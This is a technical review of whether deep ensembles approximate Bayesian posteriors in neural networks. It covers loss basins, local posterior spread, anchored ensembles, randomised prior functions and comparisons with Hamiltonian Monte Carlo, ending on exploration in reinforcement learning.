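Swapping two neurons produces a new basin with the same predictions, so basins matter only if they contain different functions. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) use the word "mode" for a unique function, and they compared networks by their predictions as well as their weights. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Solutions from different starts had almost orthogonal weight vectors, which is weak evidence by itself that their functions differ, because a permuted copy of a network can also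 be far away in weight space. But the solutions also disagreed about the labels of many test images, much more than snapshots from a single training run did.

They divided the fraction of images on which two networks disagree by the error rate, since inaccurate networks disagree more easily. They also sampled around each trained network with four methods that take little computation, namely randomly dropping neurons, stepping in random directions, and fitting two kinds of Gaussian to the last stretch of training. Independently trained networks combined accuracy and diversity better than any of these, and the gap grew with harder datasets and stronger networks. On photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training images, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far several predicted distributions lie from their average) was 0.384 between independent runs, 0.153 within one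 run and 0.034 for the simplest Gaussian. The starting weights contributed more to the diversity than the order of the training examples, though both contributed.

These results are good evidence that random starts reach different functions, but they don't show that the basins are separate. Loss is high on the straight line between two independent solutions, but Fort and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that a curved path of low loss connects them. Accuracy stays nearly constant along this path while the predictions change. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a single chain produced samples with diverse predictions, even though it is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions. Splitting the same computing budget over two or three chains improved the results only slightly. The posterior therefore seems to contain connected regions in which many different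 functions fit the data.

The members of an ensemble need to make different predictions, but they don't need to be in separate basins. It is still an open question whether ensembles have the right amount of diversity. Fort and colleagues compared them mainly with approximations that need little compute, and an ensemble can be more diverse than a poor approximation without matching the posterior's diversity.

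### One point per basin

*Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, lists the lack of uncertainty around each mode as the main drawback of ensembles. On its small test problem, an ensemble did better than simple variational inference, which fits one tractable distribution to the posterior, but the ensemble's mean and standard deviation clearly differed from those of a long sampling run. The ensemble of two-weight models in the previous section has the same defect. With a symmetric initialisation, it divides its members correctly between the two balanced weight pairs, but they all predict the same slope.

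The obvious remedy is to replace each point with a small distribution around it. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on two image datasets, one of sentences labelled by sentiment and one of molecular properties. They trained every network 30 times and built ensembles of up to 20 members, with several ways of adding local spread:

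- SWAG continues training at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through.
- The last-layer Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the weights of the final layer only, using the curvature of the loss. A refined version bends this Gaussian into a more flexible shape.

They also tried SWA, which averages the weights visited during the extra training and so keeps one point per member. The table gives each method's average rank by log score on test data, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

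| Members | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA (one averaged point) | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Refined last-layer Laplace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Local spread helps a single network and small ensembles, but with ten or more members, the two methods that use one point per member rank best. When Jordahn and colleagues shrank the local Gaussians of the image classifiers, the log score improved in all but one case. In large ensembles, local spread still detected out-of-distribution inputs slightly better, but it gave a worse score on ordinary inputs.

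A more recent experiment, in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, supports the same conclusion. It ran sampling chains starting from every member of a deep ensemble, and the samples added at most 0.42% to the log score, far less than the ensemble had gained over its average member.

So in practice, one point per member is enough once there are ten or so members. But this conclusion rests on test scores, and a basin's average prediction could still differ from that of its central point. Jordahn and colleagues offer several reasons why local spread might not improve the score even if the true posterior would. The Gaussians are crude, and the prior over weights may be poor. They also tuned each member's spread separately, although an average of individually well-calibrated networks can be underconfident. Spread does seem to help approximate the posterior itself.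 *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) added random noise, such as dropout, inside each ensemble member and found that these ensembles approximated the posterior more accurately than ordinary ones in a number of settings.

### Where the members land

An ensemble gives every member the weight $1/M$. This is correct if the members are draws from the posterior, because a basin with twice the probability then receives twice as many members. A basin's posterior probability depends on both its depth and its width. If the posterior near the minimum $w_i$ is roughly Gaussian in $d$ weights, then

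$$P_i \;\propto\; p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_i)\, p(w_i)\, \frac{(2\pi)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H_i}},$$

where $H_i$ is the curvature matrix of the negative log posterior at $w_i$. Jordahn and colleagues checked equal weighting by choosing the weights that gave the best predictions on validation data. The best weights were almost perfectly uniform: their entropy was more than 99.99% of the maximum. This shows that the members are about equally useful for prediction, as one would expect of networks that came out of the same procedure. It does not measure how much posterior probability lies around each.

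Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out where the members land. They idealise training as gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a loss $\ell$. Each member draws its start from the initialisation distribution $Q_0$ and then follows

$$\frac{d w}{d t} = -\nabla \ell(w).$$

Nothing in this equation is random after the start, so the start fixes the end point. Let $m_1, m_2, \dots$ be the local minima, and let $\Theta_i$ be the set of starts from which the path ends at $m_i$, which is the basin of attraction of $m_i$. The technical part of the proof rules out paths that drift forever. It uses a version of the Łojasiewicz inequality, which prevents the gradient from fading too quickly near a point where it vanishes. Starts that lead to a ridge or saddle have probability zero. A member therefore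 ends at $m_i$ exactly when its start lies in $\Theta_i$, which gives Theorem 1 of the paper: as training time grows, the distribution of each member approaches

$$Q_\infty = \sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\, \delta_{m_i},$$

where $\delta_{m_i}$ is a distribution with all its probability at the point $m_i$.

The posterior probability $P_i$ does not appear in this result. Suppose a loss with a single weight has minima at $-1$ and $2$ with a ridge at $0.5$ between them. If the initialisation is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, 69% of the members end at $-1$ and 31% at $2$. Moving the initialisation to $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$ reverses the two shares. Now let the total loss at $2$ be lower by 5, with equal curvature at both minima and a flat prior. The posterior favours the minimum at $2$ by $e^5 \approx 148$ to 1, but the ensemble's shares do not change. If new observations exactly repeated the old ones, the loss would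 double everywhere and the posterior odds would rise to about 22,000 to 1. The minima and the ridge would stay in place, so a new ensemble initialised from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ would again split 69 to 31.

The initialisation thus acts like a prior, since it determines how much each solution counts. Bayes' rule would multiply a prior by the likelihood, whereas here the data affect the ensemble only through the positions of the minima and the borders between their basins.

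Weight decay doesn't change this. If $\ell$ includes the penalty, the theorem applies to the penalised loss, whose minima are the local MAP estimates. The penalty moves the minima and the borders, but the initialisation still determines how many members end at each minimum.

In a real network the minima usually form continuous sets instead of isolated points, as with the curve $uv = 1$, where the balance of the starting weights determined the end point. Wild and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for such sets and that the limit still depends on $Q_0$. Adding members only improves the estimate of this limit. In the El Niño study *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, skill levelled off at about 10 to 20 of the 100 members. The paper accepts that even an infinite ensemble would not converge to the true posterior.

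### Twenty particles and 2,000 minima

Wild and colleagues derive ensembles and Bayesian inference from one optimisation problem. Instead of seeking one weight vector, they seek a distribution $Q$ over weight vectors that minimises

$$\int \ell(w)\, dQ(w) + \lambda\, D(Q, P),$$

where $P$ is a reference distribution and $D$ penalises departures from it. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) and $\lambda = 1$, the unique solution is the posterior under the prior $P$. Particles that start at random can move towards it by following

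$$dw = -\nabla\left[\ell(w) - \log p(w)\right] dt + \sqrt{2}\, dB,$$

where $dB$ is random noise. Without the noise, this is the training of a deep ensemble with weight decay. The noise is what lets a particle leave a poor basin, and over unlimited time it erases the influence of the starting point. With $\lambda = 0$ the penalty disappears as well, which leaves the ordinary ensemble without weight decay. They conclude that an ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word."

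The noisy particles predicted better than the ordinary ensemble on only some problems, although one would expect them to predict better. In their 2023 experiments on eight small regression datasets, Wild and colleagues compared an ordinary ensemble, a noisy one and a noisy one whose members also repel each other. The ordinary ensemble had the lowest test loss on three datasets, the noisy one on three and the repelling one on two. The differences were sometimes large. On the protein dataset, the ordinary ensemble's loss was 11.2, while the other two had losses of 43.2 and 48.8. On the naval propulsion dataset, the repelling ensemble's loss was $-3.0$, while the other two had losses of $-0.4$ and $3.5$.

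Their explanation is that practical ensembles have far fewer members than the loss has minima. They illustrate this with the loss $-|\sin w|$ on the interval from $-1000\pi$ to $1000\pi$, which has 2,000 minima. When they started 20 particles at the same random places under each of the three schemes, the particles ended in the same minima, and their final positions hardly differed. Noise moved particles around within their basins but not into other basins, and there were too few particles for the repulsion to have much effect.

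The toy problem favours ordinary ensembles because the chance of landing in a basin exactly equals its posterior probability. This holds because all 2,000 basins have the same depth and width, and the initialisation and the prior are both uniform. The example shows why the noise makes little difference when there are few particles and training time is limited, but it can't show what happens when most starts lead to the wrong basins, as in the example with two minima.

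### An exact posterior under a learned prior

The verdict of Wild and colleagues assumes a prior that the modeller fixes in advance. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, drop that assumption and reach the opposite conclusion, that deep ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging. Empirical Bayes is the practice of choosing the prior that makes the observed data most probable. One maximises the marginal likelihood

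$$p_\pi(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, d\pi(w)$$

over a set of candidate priors $\pi$. Statisticians often do this for a few settings, such as the variance of a Gaussian prior. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues allow every possible distribution over the weights.

Their proof uses the evidence lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds $\log p_\pi(\mathcal{D})$. For a prior $\pi$ and an approximate posterior $q$ it equals

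$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first term is largest when $q$ puts all its probability on maximum-likelihood weights, and the second is at best zero, when $q = \pi$. With no restriction on the prior, both conditions can hold at once, so the optimal solutions are exactly those in which $q$ and $\pi$ are the same distribution over maximum-likelihood weights. That distribution is also the true posterior, because the likelihood has the same value $c$ at all these weights and so cancels when Bayes' rule is normalised. If all $M$ members reach the maximum likelihood, the equal mixture of the $M$ points is such a distribution, and averaging the members' predictions gives the exact posterior predictive under that prior.

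The mathematics is correct, but the result supports ensembles less than it seems to. The procedure uses the data twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it, and the second use has no effect because the prior already equals the posterior. For example, if a coin lands heads three times in three tosses, the unrestricted prior that makes the data most probable puts all its probability on a coin that always lands heads. The posterior is the same, so it predicts heads on the next toss with certainty, whereas a uniform prior over the coin's bias would give heads a probability of 80%. Using the data twice does little harm when the data set only one or two numbers in the prior, but here they set the entire distribution.

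A prior made of $M$ points also gives probability zero to every other setting of the weights, so no later observation could move the posterior outside those $M$ points. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that one could call such priors "too strong" because they make Bayesian inference trivial. They suggest that a prior with most of its mass near the best weights, instead of all of it exactly on them, might work better.

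The proposition also covers an ensemble with one member. A single maximum-likelihood network is a point mass on the maximising set, so it too is an exact posterior under a learned prior, as is any unequal weighting of several such networks. The result therefore cannot explain why five networks estimate uncertainty better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues recognise that it gives no criterion for choosing among the optimal priors, and guess that the most diverse might be best. The advantage of ensembles would have to come from that diversity rather than from the exactness of the averaging.

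The assumption of equal likelihoods also breaks easily in practice. Suppose two members have average training losses that differ by 0.001 on 50,000 examples. Their log-likelihoods then differ by 50, so with equal prior probabilities, the posterior probability of the member with the lower loss would be about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times that of the other. Weight decay and early stopping keep members away from the exact maximum, so the posterior would usually give real members very unequal weights.

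Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues are right that their claim does not contradict Wild and colleagues'. An ensemble is a posterior under a prior reverse-engineered from the ensemble, but it isn't a posterior sample under a prior fixed beforehand. Only a prior fixed beforehand meets the definition this reference has used so far and can express what the modeller believed before seeing the data.

### Training randomness as uncertainty

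*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) offers another defence, which needs no prior. It starts from the mutual information between the label and the weights, a Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks give the label "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 with entropy 0.69, each individual entropy is 0.33, and the difference of 0.37 measures their disagreement.

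Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap, which refits the model many times with randomly reweighted training examples, can estimate this quantity for large datasets. They split the bootstrap estimate into a part from reweighting the data and a part from the random seed of training. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed, so it measures only the effect of the seed. In experiments on four classification tasks, the data part was 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on a medical dataset with only 900 training images. The ensemble's estimate was 84 to 98% as large as the seed part and ranked the test inputs in almost the same order.

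The experiments help show what ensembles measure, but the link to the Bayesian quantity is weak. The theorem is about the maximum-likelihood estimate and assumes that the data identify the weights. Under that assumption, perfect training would give the same answer for every seed, so the seed part would be zero. In the experiments the seed part dominates, which suggests that these networks violate the theorem's conditions. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that the seed part approximates Bayesian uncertainty. Jain and Bates list the assumption among their limitations.

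Experiments with prior-data fitted networks also suggest that some disagreement persists when data is plentiful. They compared several copies trained from different seeds on separate streams of synthetic data. The excess loss due to limited data kept shrinking in proportion to the amount of data, but beyond about 10,000 training datasets the rate at which copies disagreed fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. More data should remove epistemic uncertainty, so to the extent that disagreement persists, it measures something else.

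### Distance from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov and colleagues measured how far ensembles are from the posterior by comparing the ensembles' predictions with those from their own HMC runs. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images, so predictions of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2) differ by 0.1. The table shows the 2021 results for a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, on the normal test images and on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage. The top row compares one HMC chain with the other two for reference.

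| Method | Agreement, normal | Total variation, normal | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against two others | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGHMC, cyclical learning rate | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 members | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
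| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

SGLD and SGHMC are samplers that need little compute. They add noise to ordinary gradient steps, much as Wild and colleagues add noise to their particles. Mean-field variational inference fits a Gaussian with independent weights.

Going from one network to 50 closes about 65% of the gap in total variation between a single network and the HMC yardstick on normal images, and about 57% on corrupted images. This puts ensembles ahead of a method commonly called Bayesian. The comparison with the samplers is closer. Izmailov and colleagues write that ensembles beat both SGLD and SGHMC in total variation on normal images, but in their figures the ensemble is worse, at 0.115, against 0.110 for SGLD and 0.109 for SGHMC without the cyclical schedule. On corrupted images, ensembles agree with HMC slightly more often than either sampler does. Ensembles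 are also more confident than HMC.

Methods closer to the posterior did not always predict better. HMC was more accurate than the ensemble on normal images (89.6% against 88.5%) but much less accurate on corrupted ones (70.9% against 77.0%). The samplers closest to HMC were also less robust to corruption than the others. An ensemble's good results on unfamiliar data are therefore no evidence that it approximates the posterior, and in this experiment they came partly from the ways it differed from HMC.

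### Mixing in functions or in weights

All of these distances rely on HMC having reached the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with the $\hat R$ diagnostic, which compares the variance of samples pooled from several chains with the variance inside each chain. A value near 1 means that the chains look alike. Most of the predicted probabilities passed this test, while some weights failed it badly. Izmailov and colleagues give more importance to the predictions, because the sampler's purpose is to produce them. The opposing view is that the posterior is a distribution over weights, and a function's probability depends on how much of weight space computes it. Chains that fail to mix in weights may therefore give functions the wrong probabilities.

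The two-weight model shows that neither test is conclusive. With one observation, $y = 1$ at $x = 1$, the exact posterior mean of the slope $uv$ is 0.62. Suppose one chain stays where $v$ is positive and another stays where $v$ is negative. Their samples of $v$ never overlap, so $\hat R$ for that weight is bad. Each chain still samples the slope correctly and gives a mean of 0.62, because reversing the signs of both weights turns one region into the other without changing any slope.

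Now suppose that one chain stays where both weights are positive and the other where both are negative. The weights again fail the test, and the slopes again pass it because the two chains produce identical distributions of slopes. But both chains miss the lines with negative slope, which have 9% of the posterior probability, and both give a mean of 0.69. Good mixing in functions shows only that the chains agree, which can happen because both are right or because both have missed the same region. Bad mixing in weights can come from a symmetry that doesn't matter or from a chain missing a region that does.

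For networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, nobody can list the regions and check. HMC's predictions give some reason for doubt away from the training data. One HMC chain chose a different class from the other two on 14% of corrupted images, whereas HMC reproduces its own answers 94% of the time on normal images. The ensemble's agreement with HMC is therefore a less reliable measure of its distance from the posterior on corrupted images, where it is 79.3%, than on normal images, where it is 91.5%.

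## Ensembles that draw a separate prior sample for each member

Weight decay pulls every member of an ordinary ensemble towards the same point, zero. In linear regression with weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so all the trained members make identical predictions, however little data there is. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* and treat it as the failure of a basic check. Pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior makes the members differ. In a simple enough model, the trained members are then exact samples from the posterior.

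Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, call the procedure randomised MAP sampling:

1. Draw a weight vector from the prior. This is the member's anchor.
2. Add random noise to the training labels (the targets), with the same variance as the noise already in the data.
3. Find the weights that minimise the usual loss plus a penalty on the distance from the anchor.
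4. Repeat for every member, with a new anchor and new noise.

Each run solves an ordinary MAP problem with a slightly perturbed prior centre and slightly perturbed data. The size of the perturbations is chosen so that the solutions have the same spread as the posterior. Related methods include randomise-then-optimise and ensemble sampling.

### One weight and one observation

Take a single weight $w$ with the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and one observation of it, $y = 1$, with noise variance 0.25. This is the earlier example with the prior directly on the slope, so the exact posterior is Gaussian with mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. A member with anchor $a \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and noisy target $\tilde y \sim \mathcal{N}(1, 0.25)$ minimises

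$$4(w - \tilde y)^2 + (w - a)^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{a + 4\tilde y}{5}.$$

A member that draws $a = -0.5$ and $\tilde y = 1.2$ therefore ends at 0.86. Over many members, the mean is $(0 + 4)/5 = 0.8$ and the variance is $(1 + 16 \times 0.25)/25 = 0.2$. A sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so this is the exact posterior. Leaving out either source of randomness keeps the mean and shrinks the variance:

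| Recipe | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor from the prior, noisy target | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Anchor from the prior, original target | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Penalty towards zero, noisy target | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Penalty towards zero, original target | 0.8 | 0 |
| Anchor with variance 5, original target | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With $n$ such observations, the anchor contributes a fraction $1/(1 + 4n)$ of the variance, which is all of it with no data, 20% after one observation and 0.25% after a hundred. The anchor therefore matters less, and target noise more, as the amount of data grows.

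### Proof for linear models

The cancellation works for any number of weights. Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs, with $y = Xw + \text{noise}$, known noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior $\mathcal{N}(0, S)$. The posterior is Gaussian with

$$C = \left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + S^{-1}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{mean} = C\,\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2},$$

where $C$ is its covariance. A member minimises $\lVert \tilde y - Xw \rVert^2/\sigma^2 + (w - a)^\top S^{-1}(w - a)$, and the solution is

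$$w = C\left(\frac{X^\top \tilde y}{\sigma^2} + S^{-1}a\right).$$

This is linear in the two Gaussian draws, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is the posterior mean, because $\tilde y$ averages to $y$ and $a$ averages to zero. The draws are independent, so their contributions to the covariance add:

$$C\left(\frac{X^\top (\sigma^2 I) X}{\sigma^4} + S^{-1} S\, S^{-1}\right)C = C\,C^{-1}\,C = C.$$

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) state this result as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dwaracherla and colleagues extend it to noise whose variance depends on the input, provided that the loss weights each example by the inverse of its noise variance and the variance of the added noise changes with the input in the same way.

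### Replacing target noise with wider anchors

All the randomness can go into the anchors instead. If the anchors have covariance $A$ and the targets stay as they are, the members have covariance $C S^{-1} A S^{-1} C$. Setting this equal to $C$ and solving for $A$ gives the first theorem of Pearce and colleagues:

$$A = S\,C^{-1} S = S + \frac{S X^\top X S}{\sigma^2}.$$

For the single weight this is $1 + 4 = 5$, as in the last row of the table. The second term measures how tightly the data constrain each weight. This isn't known for a neural network before training, so Pearce and colleagues drop the term and draw the anchors from the prior itself, without target noise.

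The ensemble then has covariance $C S^{-1} C$, which is generally too small. If the weights are rescaled so that the prior variance is 1 in every direction, then in a direction where the data reduce the variance to a fraction $r$, the ensemble's variance is $r^2$, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.2 becomes 0.04. The ensemble is exact when $r = 1$, where the data leave the prior unchanged, and in the limit $r = 0$, where the data fix the weights completely, as happens in every constrained direction when the data contain no noise. Correlations between weights tend to be too strong. In a three-weight example from Pearce and colleagues, the true variances are 0.95, 0.59 and 0.64, the ensemble's are 0.49, 0.22 and 0.22, and the correlation between the first two weights is 0.59 instead of 0.32.

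A modeller might hope to compensate by widening all the anchors equally. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that this cannot work in general. Let $\gamma_i$ be the signal-to-noise ratio of one observation along direction $i$, averaged over inputs, and let $\bar\gamma$ be the mean of these ratios over all $d$ directions. After $T$ observations, any ensemble that has the correct mean but no target noise differs from the posterior by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least

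$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln \frac{1 + T\bar\gamma}{1 + T\gamma_i}.$$

The bound is zero if all the ratios are equal. With two directions whose ratios are 1 and 0.01, it is 1.29 after 100 observations. It is positive because, by the formula for $A$, the anchor variance has to grow by a factor of about $1 + T\gamma_i$, which is 101 in one direction and 2 in the other, and no single factor fits both.

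### The loss of an anchored ensemble

Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, applied anchoring to neural networks. The motivation was a dilemma. Without a penalty, the members overfit the data, and with a penalty towards zero, they become too similar. For regression, member $j$ of an anchored ensemble minimises

$$\text{Loss}_j = \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - \hat y_j \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2}\,(w_{j,i} - a_{j,i})^2,$$

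where $\hat y_j$ are its predictions, $N$ is the number of examples and $s_i^2$ is the prior variance of weight $i$. For classification, cross-entropy replaces the squared error and the coefficient becomes $1/(2s_i^2)$. Training is otherwise unchanged, so the method is as easy to run in parallel as an ordinary ensemble.

The 2018 version used each network's initial weights as its anchor, so the penalty pulled the network back to where it had started. By 2020, Pearce and colleagues had found that drawing the anchor and the starting point separately worked better. In 2018 they had presented anchoring as making an ensemble perform Bayesian inference, but in 2020 they called the result approximate, because the anchors come from the plain prior.

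### Adding a fixed random function

Osband and colleagues proposed another version, randomised prior functions. Each member adds a trainable network $f_m$ to a network $p_m$ whose random weights stay fixed, so its prediction is $f_m(x) + p_m(x)$. Training fits this sum to a noisy or resampled copy of the data, so $f_m$ learns to correct $p_m$ where there are examples. Elsewhere, the prediction depends on $p_m$ and on how the correction generalises.

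In a linear model the two versions are the same. If $a$ holds the weights of the fixed function and $\delta$ those of the correction, the member computes $x^\top(a + \delta)$. Penalising $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ therefore penalises the squared distance of the total weight $w = a + \delta$ from the anchor $a$. In the one-weight example, a member with $a = -0.5$ and $\tilde y = 1.2$ learns the correction $4(1.2 + 0.5)/5 = 1.36$, so its total weight is again $0.86$.

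Osband and colleagues illustrate the need for a prior with a dataset of eleven evenly spaced points, whose targets are all 0 except the last, which is 5. An ordinary ensemble of small networks fits the points exactly and shows almost no uncertainty anywhere. Resampling the data makes the members disagree to the right of the last point, because some are trained without the 5. To the left they still agree, because every target there is 0. Only the anchor or the added function makes them differ there.

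### Whether the prior is over weights or over functions

An anchored ensemble has a prior over weights, because its penalty measures distance in weight space. A randomised prior function $p_m$ can come from any distribution over functions and need not be a network. Osband and colleagues prefer to express prior beliefs in output space because it usually has far fewer dimensions than weight space. They also want the initial weights to serve only as a starting point for training. However, their method works only partly in function space. The fixed function is drawn from a prior over functions, but which functions training can most easily add to it depends on the weights of $f_m$, through either an explicit penalty or the path of gradient descent.

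The versions give different results once the output is no longer linear in the weights, as in the two-weight model $f(x) = uvx$. This example uses the priors and the observation from the earlier sections, without target noise. The anchors $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.25, 1)$ both compute a line of slope 0.25. Anchored training ends at slope 0.88 from the first and 0.91 from the second, because it depends on the anchor weights and not only on the line they compute. With the added function, training ends at slope 0.75 for both draws.

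When a fixed function is added to each member, the correction stops 0.25 short of its target, as in ordinary MAP training of this model. If the fixed function's slope is below 0.75, the sum's slope ends at exactly 0.75, and if it is above 1.25, the sum's slope ends at exactly 1.25. Slopes in between do not change. Under the implied prior, 86% of the members end at 0.75, although the exact posterior for the slope has a standard deviation of 0.48. Adding noise to the targets spreads the members out again, but their mean stays near 0.8, while the exact posterior mean is 0.62. A method can therefore pass the test in a linear model and still fail in a model with only two weights.

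The versions agree only if the output is linear in the weights, for example when only the last layer is trained on fixed features. Very wide networks behave almost linearly during training, but their ensembles need a further correction for the members to be posterior samples.

### What real networks break

The proof assumes that the output is linear in the weights, that the prior and the noise are Gaussian with known variances, and that every run reaches the minimum of its loss. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so its posterior is not Gaussian and its loss has many minima.

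Pearce and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption for the region around one minimum. They froze all but one weight of a trained network, varied that weight, and found likelihood curves that looked roughly Gaussian. This evidence is weak, because one-dimensional slices can't show the shape of the whole region. In the two-weight model, the likelihood is an exact Gaussian in $u$ when $v$ is fixed, and vice versa. But the joint likelihood is concentrated along the curve $uv = 1$, which no Gaussian describes.

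They also expect many of the minima to be interchangeable copies created by symmetries, in which case it would not matter which one a member reaches. That may be true of some minima, but Fort and colleagues found in experiments that independently trained networks often compute different functions. As in an ordinary ensemble, the starting weights still influence which minimum a member reaches, whatever that minimum's posterior probability. Wrapping the optimisation in a Markov chain Monte Carlo procedure can be more accurate but needs more computation.

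Pearce and colleagues argue that the conditions under which plain anchors are exact hold partly in real networks. Some weights do not affect any training prediction, and some groups of weights can compensate for one another perfectly. In both cases, the variance in certain directions stays at its prior value, where $r = 1$.

### Comparisons with reference posteriors

On six data points, ensembles of ten anchored networks with one hidden layer produced uncertainty bands close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and of the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. Mean-field variational inference and dropout, which randomly switches neurons off, both captured the uncertainty between data points poorly. Pearce and colleagues also measured the ensemble's divergence from the Gaussian process on the Boston house price dataset. The divergence fell as they widened the networks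 from 4 to 1,024 neurons and enlarged the ensemble from 3 to 40 members, but a small difference remained even at the largest setting, as the theory predicts for anchors without target noise. These comparisons are the most direct evidence for the method, though they cover only small problems and shallow networks.

On ten regression datasets, Pearce and colleagues compared the log scores of their anchored ensembles with those that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had published for deep ensembles. Lower scores are better. The anchored ensembles did much better on the three datasets with almost no noise, with 0.96 against 1.38 on energy use, $-7.17$ against $-5.63$ on naval propulsion and 0.37 against 1.18 on yachts. On the three noisiest datasets they were level or slightly worse, at 2.89 against 2.83 on proteins, 0.95 against 0.94 on wine and 3.60 against 3.35 on songs. Leaving out target noise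 should do the least harm when the data contain little noise. But the deep ensembles also had an advantage on noisy data, because their networks estimated a separate noise level for each input. The benchmark is also a doubtful test of uncertainty. A single network with one constant variance scored 0.57 on energy use, better than either ensemble, and Pearce and colleagues question the benchmark's validity.

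### Confidence on unfamiliar images

In 2020, Pearce and colleagues trained classification networks on eight of the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table gives the share of predictions with at least 90% confidence for ensembles of five networks.

| Images | No penalty | Penalty towards zero | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training classes | 73.3% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
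| The two held-out classes | 58.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 30.1% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Random noise | 4.5% | 14.3% | 0.6% |

The anchored ensemble made the least confident predictions on images very unlike clothing, but not on the held-out classes, which are the hardest to tell apart from the training data. Its accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 89.0% for the ensemble without a penalty and 87.8% for the one with a penalty towards zero. Experiments on film reviews and CIFAR-10 gave a similar pattern. Lower confidence on images unlike the training data is desirable in itself, but there was no reference posterior to compare these networks with, so the results can't show that anchoring brought them closer to one.

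### Predictions for several inputs at once

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest why ordinary test scores may miss the benefit of a prior. Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for each of two similar photographs, and the other gives 0.1 for each. The average for each photograph is 0.5, and the probability that both show cats is $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$. If both members gave 0.5 instead, the averages would be the same, but the probability that both show cats would be 0.25. Scores for joint predictions, which cover several labels together, can distinguish these cases, but scores for one input at a time cannot.

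They compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles that use randomised prior functions, on synthetic problems and on CIFAR-10 with between 10 and 50,000 training images. Both scored about the same on single predictions, but the prior functions clearly improved joint predictions of ten labels. Resampling the data did not help further on CIFAR-10 once they had tuned the scale of the prior functions for each problem. Resampling did help when they corrupted a quarter of the labels in half of the classes, so that noise varied between inputs. In that experiment the prior functions alone barely helped. This fits the theorem about unequal signal-to-noise ratios, although the theorem covers only linear regression.

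### Decisions and later work

Joint predictions matter most to a system that has to decide what to explore. Osband and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In their hardest family of problems, the agent moves left or right on an $N \times N$ grid. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, and the agent earns the reward only if it goes right every time. An agent that has seen only zero or negative rewards has no reason to keep exploring unless some ensemble member happens to predict a reward in places the agent has not visited.

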